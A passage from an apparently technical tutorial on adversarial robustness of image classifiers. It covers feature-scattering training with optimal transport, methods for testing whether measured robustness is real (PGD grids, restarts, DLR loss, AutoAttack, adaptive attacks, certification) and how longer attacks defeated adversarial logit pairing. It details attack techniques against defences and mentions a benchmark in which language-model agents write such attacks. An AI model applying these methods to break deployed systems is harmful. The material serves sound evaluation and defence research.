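| Clean image 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Clean image 2 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

Each copy has moved so far that the network's output on it now resembles the output on the other clean image more than the output on its own original. Three ways of matching the batches give three different distances:

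| Matching | Plan | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | 0.5 on each image and its own copy | 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.45 |
| Uniform | 0.25 on all four pairs | 0.25 × (0.4 + 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.5) = 0.30 |
| Optimal transport | 0.5 on each image and the other's copy | 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.15 |

With two images, the constraints leave only one free variable. If the plan puts weight $a$ on each pair of an image and its own copy, it must put $0.5 - a$ on each crossed pair. The cost is then $0.15 + 0.6a$, which is lowest at $a = 0$.

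The difference matters because the attack is designed to make the distance large. Suppose it made the two images exchange outputs. Identity matching would give a large distance, since both copies would be far from their originals, but optimal transport would give a distance of zero, because the batch would still contain the same two outputs. To make the optimal transport distance large, the attack has to scatter the features, that is, move the copies to places where no clean image in the batch already lies.

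If every feature vector has length 1, the uniform matching cost equals 1 minus the dot product of the average clean vector and the average perturbed vector. Each perturbed copy therefore moves away from the average direction of the clean batch, whichever image it came from.

When every copy stays closer to its own original than to any other clean image, optimal transport matches each copy to its original, just as identity matching does. The two differ only when copies move near other images. That may happen often in a classifier, because images of the same class tend to get similar logits, so swapping their matches changes the total distance very little.

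### The Sinkhorn solver

Finding the exact optimal plan means solving a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem. Cuturi (2013) notes in *Sinkhorn Distances* that the computation becomes prohibitive with more than a few hundred points. A training batch is smaller, but the problem must be solved again at every training step.

Cuturi's remedy was to add a term that favours spread-out plans:

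$$\min_T\; \sum_{i,j} T_{ij}\, c_{ij} + \gamma \sum_{i,j} T_{ij} \log T_{ij} .$$

The constraints on $T$ stay the same, and γ sets the strength of the smoothing. Peyré (2025) explains in *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* that the added term makes the problem strictly convex, so there is exactly one best plan. A simple procedure called the Sinkhorn algorithm finds it. The algorithm starts from the matrix with entries $e^{-c_{ij}/\gamma}$, which are largest where $c_{ij}$ is smallest. It then rescales the rows and columns in turn until both have the required sums, as *A Review on Modern Computational Optimal Transport Methods* (2020) describes. Cuturi found this method several orders of magnitude faster than the transport solvers of the time.

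With γ = 0.1, the starting matrix for the two-image example is

$$\begin{pmatrix} e^{-4} & e^{-1} \\ e^{-2} & e^{-5} \end{pmatrix} \approx \begin{pmatrix} 0.018 & 0.368 \\ 0.135 & 0.007 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Scaling each row to sum to 0.5 gives

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.024 & 0.476 \\ 0.476 & 0.024 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The columns now also sum to 0.5, so the algorithm can stop. These numbers happen to work out quickly, but most batches need several rounds. The plan's transport cost is 0.164, slightly above the exact minimum of 0.15. With γ = 1, the cost would be 0.28, close to the 0.30 of uniform matching, because heavy smoothing spreads the weight over all the pairs. With γ = 0.01, the value that Zhang and Wang use, the cost is 0.15 to many decimal places.

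### One step away from the clean batch

After the solver finds a plan, the algorithm holds it fixed and computes the gradient of the total cost with respect to the pixels of the perturbed images. If the plan is exactly optimal, this gives the same gradient as letting the plan change with the pixels, because a tiny change in the best plan does not affect the cost to first order. In the two-image example, the plan pairs the copy of image 1 with clean image 2, so the gradient moves that copy away from clean image 2, whereas identity matching would move it away from clean image 1.

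The random start is essential because each copy would otherwise begin with the same logits as its original. The cosine distance between the two would be at its minimum of zero, where its gradient is also zero, so under identity matching the copy would have no direction to move in. Optimal transport with a small γ would have nearly the same problem.

The step size equals the whole budget, so the step pushes many pixels past the limit. If the noise has already moved a pixel in the direction of the step, the projection brings it back to the limit, 8/255 from its original value. If the noise has moved it the other way, the step carries it back past its original value, and it stops short of the limit. On average, the final change is three quarters of the budget, or 6/255, ignoring pixels that reach pure black or white.

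The full training problem is

$$\min_\theta\; \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^n L(\theta, x'_i, y_i) \quad\text{where}\quad (x'_1,\dots,x'_n) = \arg\max_{\|x'_i - x_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon} D(\mu,\nu) .$$

In the min-max problem of Mądry and colleagues, the attacker maximises the same loss that the defender minimises. In feature scattering, the attacker maximises the distance between the clean and perturbed batches, while the defender minimises cross-entropy. The argument from Danskin's theorem therefore no longer applies. A low training loss does not indicate, even approximately, a low worst-case loss, because the perturbed images are far from the clean batch in the network's representation but need not be the ones it is most likely to misclassify.

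Feature scattering takes fairly little compute to train because it uses only one attack step. As in the earlier count for TRADES, an ordinary training step takes about as much compute as three forward passes, and each attack step about as much as two. Feature scattering adds one forward pass for the clean logits and one attack step, for a total of about six forward passes. Adversarial training with seven attack steps adds 14, for a total of about 17. The solver uses little compute compared with the network, because it handles only a matrix with one entry for each pair of images in the batch.

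Using a single step can also make robust accuracy collapse, as Wong and colleagues had seen. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) found the same collapse in two one-step methods. Those methods maximise the classification loss, so the result does not carry over directly to feature scattering, but it is a good reason to test any model trained with a single step against many-step attacks.

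### The argument that scattering is a coupled regulariser

Zhang and Wang also describe feature scattering as regularisation, meaning an extra term that discourages some solutions during training. Most regularisers are a sum of separate terms, one per image, but Zhang and Wang argue that feature scattering corresponds to a term that couples the images in a batch, because each perturbation depends on every image in the batch.

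Zhang and Wang first stated this as a theorem. According to the NeurIPS meta-review (2019), the reviewers agreed that the theorem was "meaningless" because the paper never defined "coupled". One could take any target loss, subtract the average loss on the clean images and call the difference a regulariser. One could also make any ordinary regulariser coupled by adding a tiny term that depends on the whole batch, without affecting the method's behaviour. The meta-review recommended dropping the theorem and explaining how the coupling happens.

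A first-order approximation gives such an explanation. If $\delta_i$ is the change to image $i$, then

$$L(\theta, x_i + \delta_i, y_i) \approx L(\theta, x_i, y_i) + \delta_i \cdot \nabla_x L(\theta, x_i, y_i) .$$

For the fast gradient sign method, $\delta_i$ is ε times the sign of the gradient, so the last term equals ε times the sum of the gradient's absolute values. This term depends on only one image and is never negative, so it penalises steep loss surfaces. For feature scattering, $\delta_i$ depends on the transport plan, and therefore on every image in the batch. Changing one image may change the plan, and the other images may then move in different directions.

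The same approximation reveals a weakness in the argument. Because scattering ignores the labels, the last term need not be positive. Some perturbations may lower the loss on their own image, and for these the extra term favours a steep loss surface. "Coupled regulariser" therefore describes how the training images arise but does not establish that the trained model will be robust, so the evidence for the method has to come from its measured results.

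### Settings

Zhang and Wang trained WRN-28-10, a wide residual network with 28 layers, for 200 epochs at a budget of 8/255. They used one attack step, γ = 0.01, batches of 60 images and label smoothing of 0.5. The smoothing is unusually strong. On CIFAR-10, it leaves about half of the target probability on the correct class and gives each of the nine wrong classes roughly 5%.

In one set of runs on CIFAR-10, feature scattering needed label smoothing to outperform ordinary adversarial training. Its accuracy under 100-step PGD was 35.3% without smoothing, 56.2% at a setting of 0.1 and 68.4% at 0.5, while the seven-step adversarial training baseline stayed between 44.8% and 47.4% at every setting. Zhang and Wang argue that scattering makes the features more diffuse, so the labels should be more diffuse too, much as mixup blends labels along with images. But smoothing also changes the gradients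 that an attack follows, so the higher scores may not mean greater robustness.

Anyone reproducing the method can start from Zhang and Wang's code release, *Feature-Scattering Adversarial Training* (2019), which includes a reference model trained on CIFAR-10.

### Reported results

The table gives the white-box results, with seven-step adversarial training as the baseline. PGD-100 is PGD with 100 steps on the cross-entropy loss. CW-100 also takes 100 steps but maximises a margin loss, the highest wrong logit minus the correct one. CW stands for Carlini and Wagner, who used this kind of loss in an earlier attack.

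| Dataset | Training | Clean accuracy | PGD-100 | CW-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial training | 85.7% | 44.8% | 45.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Feature scattering | 90.0% | 68.6% | 60.6% |
| SVHN | Adversarial training | 93.9% | 46.0% | 47.3% |
| SVHN | Feature scattering | 96.2% | 52.0% | 50.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | Adversarial training | 59.9% | 22.3% | 23.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Feature scattering | 73.9% | 46.2% | 30.6% |

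CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has a hundred classes. On all three datasets, Zhang and Wang reported higher accuracy than the baseline, both on clean images and under attack. Defences that improve robustness tend to lower clean accuracy, so this result was unusual. On CIFAR-10, the reported gain in accuracy over the baseline was 23.8 percentage points under PGD-100 and 15.2 under CW-100.

The choice of loss makes a large difference to feature scattering's measured accuracy, but changes the baseline's by at most 1.3 points on any dataset. On CIFAR-10, feature scattering's accuracy is 8 points lower under CW-100 than under PGD-100, so at least 8% of the test images have adversarial examples that PGD-100 failed to find. On CIFAR-100, the figure is at least 15.6%. The CW-100 column is therefore a better starting point for comparing the methods, though its figures are still only upper bounds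 on robust accuracy. Zhang and Wang attributed the gains to real improvement in the model rather than gradient masking, but some reviewers doubted the evaluation, and AutoAttack later gave a much lower score on CIFAR-10.

### What the ablations isolate

An ablation changes one part of a method and keeps the rest, to find out how much that part contributes. Zhang and Wang ran two on CIFAR-10. In one, they perturbed the training images with random noise, with an attack that used the correct label, or with feature scattering. In the other, they kept the label-free attack and varied the matching. The figures below are rounded to whole percentages.

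| Part varied | Version | Clean accuracy | PGD-100 | CW-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | Random noise | 95% | 18% | 26% |
| Perturbation | Attack using the label | 87% | 55% | 50% |
| Matching | Uniform | 90% | 55% | 51% |
| Matching | Identity | 87% | 56% | 51% |
| Both | Feature scattering with optimal transport | 90% | 69% | 61% |

The random-noise version tests whether the rest of the recipe, including the smoothing, is enough without a search for damaging perturbations. It was not, although its 18% is well above the near-zero score of an ordinary network. The version whose attack uses the label tests whether scattering adds anything to one-step adversarial training with the same settings. By these measurements, scattering adds about 14 points under PGD-100 and 10 under CW-100. These figures are a fairer estimate of its contribution than the 23.8- and 15.2-point gains over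 the seven-step baseline, because the label-using version already beats that baseline.

Identity matching is the most informative row. As one NeurIPS reviewer observed, feature scattering combines an attack that ignores labels with perturbations that depend on the whole batch, and identity matching keeps only the label-free attack. Each copy moves away from its own original, much as in virtual adversarial training but with cosine distance instead of KL divergence. The result is within about two points of the attack that uses the label. Removing the label, which was the original motivation, therefore accounts for little of the measured gain, and nearly all of the gain appears when optimal transport replaces identity matching.

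Uniform matching does no better than identity matching, even though it also makes each perturbation depend on the whole batch. That dependence is therefore not enough on its own, and the choice of partners seems to matter. Consistent with this, accuracy under PGD-100 rose from 58.7% with batches of 40 to 68.4% with batches of 60, then stayed level up to 80. A batch of 60 contains about six images of each CIFAR-10 class, which gives the solver several plausible partners for every copy.

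The choice of solver had a smaller effect. When Zhang and Wang replaced Sinkhorn with IPOT, another approximate optimal transport method, accuracy fell by about one point under PGD-100 and about four under CW-100. All of these comparisons use the same two gradient-based attacks, so a component that only masked gradients would look as useful as one that made the model more robust.

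## Testing whether measured robustness is real

A model can score well under PGD because it is robust or because its gradients lead PGD astray, and the score alone does not reveal which. A careful evaluation therefore rules out the possible reasons for an attack's failure one at a time. For a pairing or scattering defence, a sensible order is:

1. Fix the threat model.
2. Train a baseline with the same architecture, training attack and perturbation budget, but no pairing.
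3. Run PGD over a grid of step sizes and iteration counts until accuracy stops falling.
4. Repeat the attack from many random starts.
5. Change the loss that the attack maximises.
6. Add an attack that uses no gradients and one that transfers from another model.
7. Raise ε until accuracy reaches zero.
8. Design an attack for this particular defence.

Most of these steps come from a checklist by Carlini and colleagues. They chose each item because it would have exposed a flaw in several published evaluations, but they warn against following the list mechanically, because a useless defence could pass every item and some of the strongest defences they knew of did not meet them all.

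### The threat model and the baseline

Testing starts with the threat model, which determines what counts as breaking the defence. An attack that needs a perturbation of 12/255 does not refute a claim of robustness at 8/255. The threat model should limit what the attacker may change and know, not how long the attacker may compute. As Carlini and colleagues point out, few realistic attackers could run 100 steps of gradient descent but not 1,000. A white-box attacker knows the pairing loss and the training settings.

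Comparing a defense with its baseline shows how much of the score comes from the pairing or feature scattering. The baseline for ALP is the same training run with λ set to zero. For clean logit pairing, the baseline keeps the Gaussian noise but drops the penalty, and for feature scattering it keeps the heavy label smoothing and the single attack step. A baseline score taken from another paper should be the lowest accuracy that any later attack achieved against that model, even if the original paper reported a higher one.

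It also helps to attack a version of the model with every defensive component removed. If that version still looks robust, the attack is failing for some reason unrelated to the defence.

### Step sizes and iteration counts

The ten-step attack on ALP's ImageNet model was too short to reach every corner of the allowed region. To avoid this, the step size times the number of steps should be at least 2ε, and preferably several times that.

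Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, describe a defence that trained several networks to make diverse predictions. Its original evaluation on CIFAR-10 used ε = 0.01 and ten steps of ε/10, which is barely enough to reach the edge from the centre. They then strengthened the attack in stages:

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ten steps of ε/10 | 48% |
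| Step size three times as large | 26% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three runs on each image | 7% |
| A newer attack on the images that survived | 0% |

None of these changes was specific to the defence. The original evaluation used several attacks, but they were all close variants of PGD with the same short schedule, so running all of them revealed little more than running one.

A simple stopping rule is to double the number of attack steps until accuracy no longer falls. Carlini and colleagues report that white-box attacks on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet with perturbations of up to 8/255 generally converge in under 100 or 1,000 steps of size 1/255, although attacks on some defences have needed a million.

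However, accuracy can also level off because the step size is wrong, so the test needs a grid of step sizes. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, ran PGD with momentum for 1,000 steps at seven step sizes, from 2ε down to ε/100. At every step size, the loss tended to level off below the value their own attack reached.

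A smaller grid contained the step sizes ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε. Across 43 models, ε/4 with momentum most often gave the lowest accuracy. A step of 2ε can cross the whole allowed region, and it tended to work best on models with masked gradients. If 2ε lowers a model's accuracy the most, its gradients may therefore be masked.

### Counting restarts

Carlini and colleagues recommend random starting points and note that at least ten have worked well in earlier studies. The results need careful counting. Suppose an attack runs three times on four images and breaks a different image each time:

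| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | broken | correct | correct | correct | 75% |
| Run 2 | correct | broken | correct | correct | 75% |
| Run 3 | correct | correct | broken | correct | 75% |
| Worst case per image | broken | broken | broken | correct | 25% |

The average over the runs is 75%, and so is the result of the strongest single run. But an attacker needs only one success on each image, so the robust accuracy is 25%. For $n$ images and $R$ runs, the correct formula is

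$$\frac1n \sum_{i=1}^n \min_{r \le R} c_{ir},$$

where $c_{ir}$ is 1 if the model classifies image $i$ correctly in run $r$ and 0 if it does not. The minimum has to come before the average.

Averaging accuracy over many restarts can greatly overstate robustness. If every run has an independent 10% chance of breaking any given image, the average stays at about 90% however many runs there are. If an image counts as correct only when it survives every run, accuracy is 35% after ten runs and 0.5% after fifty.

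The same rule applies to combining different attacks. One CIFAR-10 model in Croce and Hein's tests kept 33.6% accuracy under one attack and 31.2% under another, but only 29.4% when they counted an image as broken if any of four attacks succeeded. An evaluation can therefore drop each image as soon as one attack breaks it and use the remaining compute on the rest.

### Why the attack's loss matters

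PGD usually maximises cross-entropy, whose gradient with respect to the pixels is

$$\nabla_x L = -(1-p_y)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{k \ne y} p_k\, \nabla_x z_k .$$

If the model is nearly certain of the correct class, $1-p_y$ and every $p_k$ in the sum are close to zero, so the gradient is too. Multiplying all the logits by a large constant has this effect without changing any prediction.

Croce and Hein proposed the difference of logits ratio (DLR) to avoid the problem:

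$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{k \ne y} z_k}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}} .$$

Here $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. The loss is positive only if the model gives a wrong label. A constant added to every logit cancels in both differences, and a positive constant that multiplies every logit cancels in the ratio.

For logits of (4, 1, 0) with the first class correct, DLR is −(4 − 1)/(4 − 0) = −0.75. The table shows what happens when the logits become ten times as large:

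| | Logits (4, 1, 0) | Logits (40, 10, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Slope of cross-entropy on the correct logit | −0.064 | about −0.0000000000001 |
| Margin loss (highest wrong logit minus correct one) | −3 | −30 |
| DLR | −0.75 | −0.75 |

PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so a tiny gradient would not weaken the attack if computers stored it exactly. But in 32-bit arithmetic, the correct class's probability at logits (40, 10, 0) rounds to exactly 1, and the correct logit's contribution to the gradient becomes zero. At (400, 100, 0), the other probabilities also round to zero, so the whole gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow.

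This also happens in real models. Croce and Hein tested a CIFAR-10 defence whose cross-entropy gradient was zero at almost every pixel. Their cross-entropy attack left it with 79.7% accuracy, close to its clean accuracy of 81.3%, but their full set of attacks reduced it to 40.2%. Dividing the logits by a constant was enough to make ordinary PGD far more effective, and this check takes one line of code on any new model.

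Targeting each wrong class separately is another way to change the loss. Croce and Hein compared an attack that targets each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes with an untargeted attack that uses five restarts, with DLR as the loss for both. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the targeted attack gave lower accuracy in 35 of 36 comparisons. A good objective can also make restarts unnecessary. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that BETA, an attack that does not rely on the usual surrogate losses, gave the same robustness estimates as AutoAttack without restarts.

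### Attacks that avoid the model's gradients

Some gradient-free attacks, like the one Uesato and colleagues used, estimate the gradient from the model's outputs. Square Attack tries random changes to the input and keeps the ones that help. The Boundary Attack needs only the predicted label and moves along the border between two classes. This attack takes many more queries, but a defence is less likely to block it by accident.

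Transfer attacks generate adversarial examples on a substitute model, so they avoid the defended model's loss surface. Carlini and colleagues recommend a substitute that is as similar to the defended model as possible and trained on the same data, so the baseline from step 2 is a natural choice. They also recommend using examples that the substitute misclassifies with high confidence, and suggest trying an adversarially trained substitute and examples that fool several substitutes at once.

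Gradient-free attacks serve mainly to detect gradient masking. An attacker with gradients has strictly more information, so white-box attacks should do better, and very few images should be breakable only by a gradient-free attack. Evaluators therefore need to compare the two kinds of attack on each image as well as overall. Random noise is an even simpler check. Carlini and colleagues suggest trying a few hundred thousand random changes on each of about a hundred images. If any of them works where PGD failed, the PGD attack needs improvement.

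A gradient-free attack's failure is weak evidence that a model is robust. These attacks are often less efficient than gradient-based ones, and a model that adds randomness to its predictions can defeat them without being robust.

### Accuracy at large budgets

Every correct attack must succeed at a large enough ε. With ε = 127.5/255, an attacker can turn any image into the same uniform grey. The model gives that grey image a single label, so worst-case accuracy cannot exceed 10% on CIFAR-10, which has ten equally common classes. With ε = 255/255, the attacker can replace the image with any other image, including one the model assigns to another class, so worst-case accuracy is zero.

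If measured accuracy is higher than any classifier could achieve at a given perturbation size ε, the attack has missed adversarial examples that exist. One defence discussed by Tramèr and colleagues had a reported accuracy of nearly 40% at ε = 0.5, where no CIFAR-10 classifier can exceed 10%. At the much smaller ε of 0.031, its reported accuracy was 57%, and a better attack reduced that to 5%.

Plotting accuracy against the perturbation budget ε makes attack failures easier to see. The curve should never rise, because a larger budget allows every change that a smaller one does. A curve that falls to zero doesn't prove robustness at small ε, though, because even a poor attack succeeds when the budget is large enough.

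### What AutoAttack runs

AutoAttack combines several of these steps in a fixed procedure with no settings to tune. It runs four attacks and counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds.

| Attack | Method | Effort per image |
|---|---|---|
| APGD-CE | PGD with an adaptive step size, maximising cross-entropy | One run of 100 steps |
| Targeted APGD-DLR | The same search with a targeted DLR loss | 100 steps for each of nine wrong classes |
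| Targeted FAB | A gradient-based search for the smallest change that alters the label | 100 steps for each of nine wrong classes |
| Square Attack | Random search without gradients | One run of 5,000 queries |

Auto-PGD (APGD) sets its own step size, starting at 2ε to explore the allowed region. In a 100-step run, it checks its progress at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has not improved since the last check and APGD did not halve the step size at that check. After halving, it continues from the best point found so far.

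Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models without random components. For all but one, accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for eight of them. For the remaining model, the accuracy under AutoAttack was within 0.03 points of that found by an evaluation that had used 180 restarts of 200 steps.

The four attacks are useful together because each fails badly on some models. APGD-CE left accuracy up to 89 points higher than the strongest of the four attacks did, Square Attack up to 70 points higher, and FAB up to 59. The largest gap for targeted APGD-DLR was under 12 points, which makes it the best single choice when compute is limited.

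AutoAttack is still the usual standard for testing robustness. *VanillaBench* (2026) describes AutoAttack as widely accepted and draws on 186 models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that uses it to score defences. Scores are comparable only if the settings match. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) left out FAB and cut the white-box attacks from 100 steps to 40, which gave accuracies about half a point above the leaderboard's. PGD and AutoAttack scores are even less comparable. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, the same training method scored 51.3% under 50-step PGD and 42.4% under AutoAttack.

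### Warning signs in a results table

A reader can often spot an unreliable evaluation without rerunning the experiments. One warning sign is a black-box attack that beats white-box attacks. k-Winners-Take-All, a defence that sets all but the largest activations in each layer to zero, makes a network's output jump after tiny changes to the image. In Croce and Hein's tests, the best gradient attack reduced its accuracy to 32.3%, but Square Attack, which is black-box, reduced it to 20.4%.

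When a gradient-free attack such as Square Attack beats gradient attacks, the gradient attacks were too weak, but the defence may still be largely sound. On MNIST, Square Attack did at least as well as every gradient attack on all nine models tested, including the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues. On that network, it beat the best gradient attack by only two points.

A wide gap between a model's accuracy under different attack losses is also suspicious. One CIFAR-10 model had 89.5% accuracy under APGD-CE and 0% under targeted APGD-DLR. For the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, the two figures were 44.8% and 44.3%. Feature scattering's original results already showed such a gap, of eight points, on CIFAR-10.

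If accuracy is still falling at the largest number of attack steps a paper reports, the attack has not converged and the final accuracy figure is too high. An iterative attack that does worse than a single-step attack probably has a bug or a bad step size. If a paper reports only one attack, one step size and one restart, readers can't make these comparisons, so the absence of warning signs is only weak evidence of robustness.

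### Adaptive attacks

An adaptive attack is designed to defeat a particular defence. Tramèr and colleagues examined thirteen defences from leading machine learning conferences and circumvented every one using known techniques. The designers had already tested almost all of these defences with some kind of adaptive attack, but many of those attacks had failed because they were copies of attacks on earlier defences or had too many parts to optimise well.

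They read the defence's paper and code, formed a hypothesis about why the original attack might have failed, and tested it with the simplest attack possible. Against k-Winners-Take-All, they suspected that the jumps made the gradients useless, so they estimated a smoothed gradient from 20,000 small changes to the image and followed it for 100 steps. Accuracy fell from 50.0% to 0.16%, whereas AutoAttack had left it at 18.5%.

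Another defence, Mixup Inference, averages the model's predictions over random blends of the input with other images. Its strongest version also used adversarial training, and its reported accuracy was 57%. Tramèr and colleagues attacked it by averaging gradients over the same kind of random blends, which reduced its accuracy to 43.9%. The adversarially trained model without Mixup Inference scored 42.5%, so almost all of the remaining robustness came from adversarial training.

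An adaptive attack also needs a loss that Tramèr and colleagues call consistent, meaning that a higher value always makes a stronger attack. The loss in feature scattering's training attack is not consistent because it ignores the labels, so that attack is a poor choice for testing the finished model.

One of their techniques seems well suited to pairing defences. The attacker picks a clean image from another class and changes the original until its logits match, minimising

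$$\| f(x') - f(x^*) \|_2^2 ,$$

where $x^*$ is the clean image from the other class. This is the squared distance from ALP's pairing loss, used to bring images of different classes together. Against a detector that relied on unusual logits, this attack reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 17%, and averaging over the detector's random noise brought it down to zero. If pairing has only distorted the cross-entropy surface, an attack on the logits themselves may find a way around it.

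Tramèr and colleagues argue that people will always have to design adaptive attacks by hand, because for any fixed attack someone can build a weak defence that stops it. Croce and Hein note that even papers that tried to follow the published guidelines sometimes evaluated their defences badly, so the field needs a test that requires no judgement. The two positions are compatible if researchers use AutoAttack as a minimum test and then run an adaptive attack.

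AI agents may take over some of the work of designing attacks. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark in which a language model receives a defence's paper and code and must write an attack that breaks it. In the paper's final version, the strongest combination of agents broke 87% of the exercise-style defences and 37% of those with real research code. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 13% of the research-code defences, and the newer Claude Opus 4 broke 30%. Those models date from 2025 or earlier, so current agents probably do considerably better.

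Any outside test, human or automated, needs working code. The benchmark's designers started with 211 defence papers that had public code, but after a few hours on each they could get the code running for only 46. Athalye and colleagues had spent five times as long reimplementing defences as attacking them. Anyone who claims a defence is robust should therefore release the exact trained model along with the code, since retraining may produce a different model.

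### What AutoAttack does not settle

AutoAttack does not measure how close its result is to the worst case. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) estimated the gap by running a large pool of attacks on 30 robust models and keeping the smallest successful change for each image. They then added up how far each attack lowered accuracy across all limits on the size of the change. For L-infinity changes, AutoAttack achieved 98.3% to 99.9% of the whole pool's reduction.

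This is reassuring for models like those they tested, nearly all of which used some form of adversarial training, but less so for a new kind of defence, because the pool itself may miss adversarial examples and most of its attacks rely on gradients. AutoAttack's error can be large when gradients are misleading, as it was for k-Winners-Take-All.

Other sets of attacks can also improve on it. In *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, Liu, Peng and Tang (2022) built sets by repeatedly adding whichever attack broke the most additional images per step of computation. They did this on adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models, then applied the sets unchanged to 45 leading defences. The sets matched or improved on earlier ones in all but one case, and in 29 cases they gave the lowest accuracy yet found.

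A robustness result at one perturbation budget ε may not hold at another. When Scionis and colleagues varied ε, all ten of their ImageNet models moved by at least two places in the L-infinity ranking. AutoAttack cannot directly test every kind of defence. For example, a system that detects and rejects suspicious inputs has to be tested with an attack designed to fool both the detector and the classifier.

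A good result applies to the particular trained model that was tested, not to the method in general. *Auto-ART* (2026), which reviews the literature and presents an automated testing tool, cites work by Li and colleagues showing that even TRADES can mask gradients at some batch sizes, learning rates and loss weights. A pairing defence therefore needs a new evaluation when λ changes.

### Certified lower bounds

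A certified bound gives a lower bound on true robustness by proving, without running an attack, that no allowed change can alter the label. The three-pixel linear model from the first section is an example. Its correct logit was 0.7, and a budget of ε could lower it by at most 9ε. The label is therefore safe for every ε below 0.7/9, or about 0.078.

Deep networks have no such simple formula. A certification method has to bound how far each layer's activations can move, and these bounds get looser with each layer. The method can therefore fail to prove that a network is robust on an image even when it is. Carlini and colleagues noted in 2019 that verification was often impractical even for networks of modest size.

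A certificate can show how much an attack may have missed. The most robust MNIST model in Croce and Hein's tests had a certified accuracy of 93.32% at a budget of 76.5/255, and AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 93.96%. Its worst-case accuracy on the test set must lie between these figures, so even a perfect attack could break at most another 0.64% of the images. Square Attack beat the gradient attacks on this model too, so this usual warning sign can appear even when a defence has proven robustness.

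Even a certificate of this kind, which proves that no adversarial example exists near a given set of test images, guarantees nothing about new images.

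## What stronger attacks did to logit pairing

Kannan and colleagues reported 27.9% accuracy for ALP on ImageNet under attacks of at most ten steps. Two groups tried longer attacks in 2018. Engstrom and colleagues attacked a single released ImageNet model and reduced its accuracy almost to zero. Mosbach and colleagues tested many models on three datasets and found that clean logit pairing (CLP) and logit squeezing lost nearly all of their apparent robustness, but ALP kept a small advantage over adversarial training in some settings.

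### The attack on the released ImageNet model

Kannan and colleagues released their code and models pretrained on ImageNet, and Engstrom and colleagues started from the released evaluation script. Its PGD attack took 20 steps by default, and just raising this to 100 significantly lowered the model's accuracy. Engstrom and colleagues then wrote their own standard PGD attack and ran it for up to 1,000 steps, or until it converged. They kept the original paper's budget of 16/255 and did not tailor the attack to ALP.

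When the attacker chose a random target class for each image, the model classified 0.6% of the attacked images correctly and assigned 98.6% to the target class. An untargeted attack reduced accuracy to 0.1%.

Engstrom and colleagues ran the same attacks on an undefended network. At 16/255, both networks had roughly 0% accuracy, but PGD generally needed more steps to converge against the ALP network. A short attack can therefore make the ALP network look more robust than the undefended one.

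A model can keep most of its measured accuracy under a longer attack. Xie and colleagues trained a ResNet-152 on adversarial images with no pairing loss. At the same budget, also with random targets, its accuracy fell from 52.5% after ten PGD steps to 39.2% after 2,000, with little further drop towards the end. The network and its training differed from the released ALP model's in many ways, so this isn't a controlled comparison.

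### Two objections to the training objective

Engstrom and colleagues also argued that ALP departs from the min-max problem of Mądry and colleagues in two ways. One is that the ALP objective they analysed applies the classification loss only to clean images, whereas the min-max problem has no term for clean images. A low value of that ALP objective therefore does not directly mean a low worst-case loss.

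They also object to the attack that ALP uses during training on ImageNet. The attacker in the min-max problem maximises the loss on the correct class, but Kannan and colleagues trained with targeted attacks, which push the network towards a chosen wrong class. For an image of a German shepherd, the change that makes "teapot" most likely is usually not the change that most increases the loss on "German shepherd", so the network doesn't train on the worst case.

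Engstrom and colleagues presented these as conceptual differences and did not train models to measure their effect. The experiments of Mosbach and colleagues, described below, partly test both.

### The models behind the published figure

Kannan and colleagues acknowledged the result in private correspondence but said the figures in their paper came from different, unreleased models. According to Engstrom and colleagues, Kannan's group was investigating those models at the time. Nobody seems to have published a re-test of them since, so no stronger attack has confirmed or refuted the 27.9% figure.

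The released and unreleased models differed. The published ImageNet figures came from an Inception-v3 and a ResNet-101. The notes to the attack code, *adversarial logit pairing analysis*, describe the attacked model as a ResNet-v2-50 and the dataset as ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels. Mosbach and colleagues add that this model's classification loss used only clean images, whereas Kannan and colleagues mainly recommend a mixture of clean and attacked images.

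Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019) also measured lower clean accuracy for ALP on ImageNet than Kannan and colleagues had reported (49.0%, compared with roughly 72%). Their paper, *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, tested 16 defences that had publicly available models. Under white-box attacks, the adversarially trained feature denoising network of Xie and colleagues did better than the other seven ImageNet models, including ALP.

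None of this is evidence that the unreleased models were robust. Another released ALP model scored 31.8% under a ten-step attack, close to the published figure, but fell to 3.6% under a stronger one. The unreleased models would probably have fallen well below 27.9% under 1,000 steps. Xie and colleagues call ALP's claimed robustness "subject to controversy" but still use the 27.9% as the best earlier result in their own comparison.

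The results table in Engstrom and colleagues' paper lists the adversarial training baseline as 1.5% instead of 3.9%. The 1.5% figure is the score of the older defence by Kurakin and colleagues. This error doesn't affect the attack on ALP.

### A wider search over attack settings

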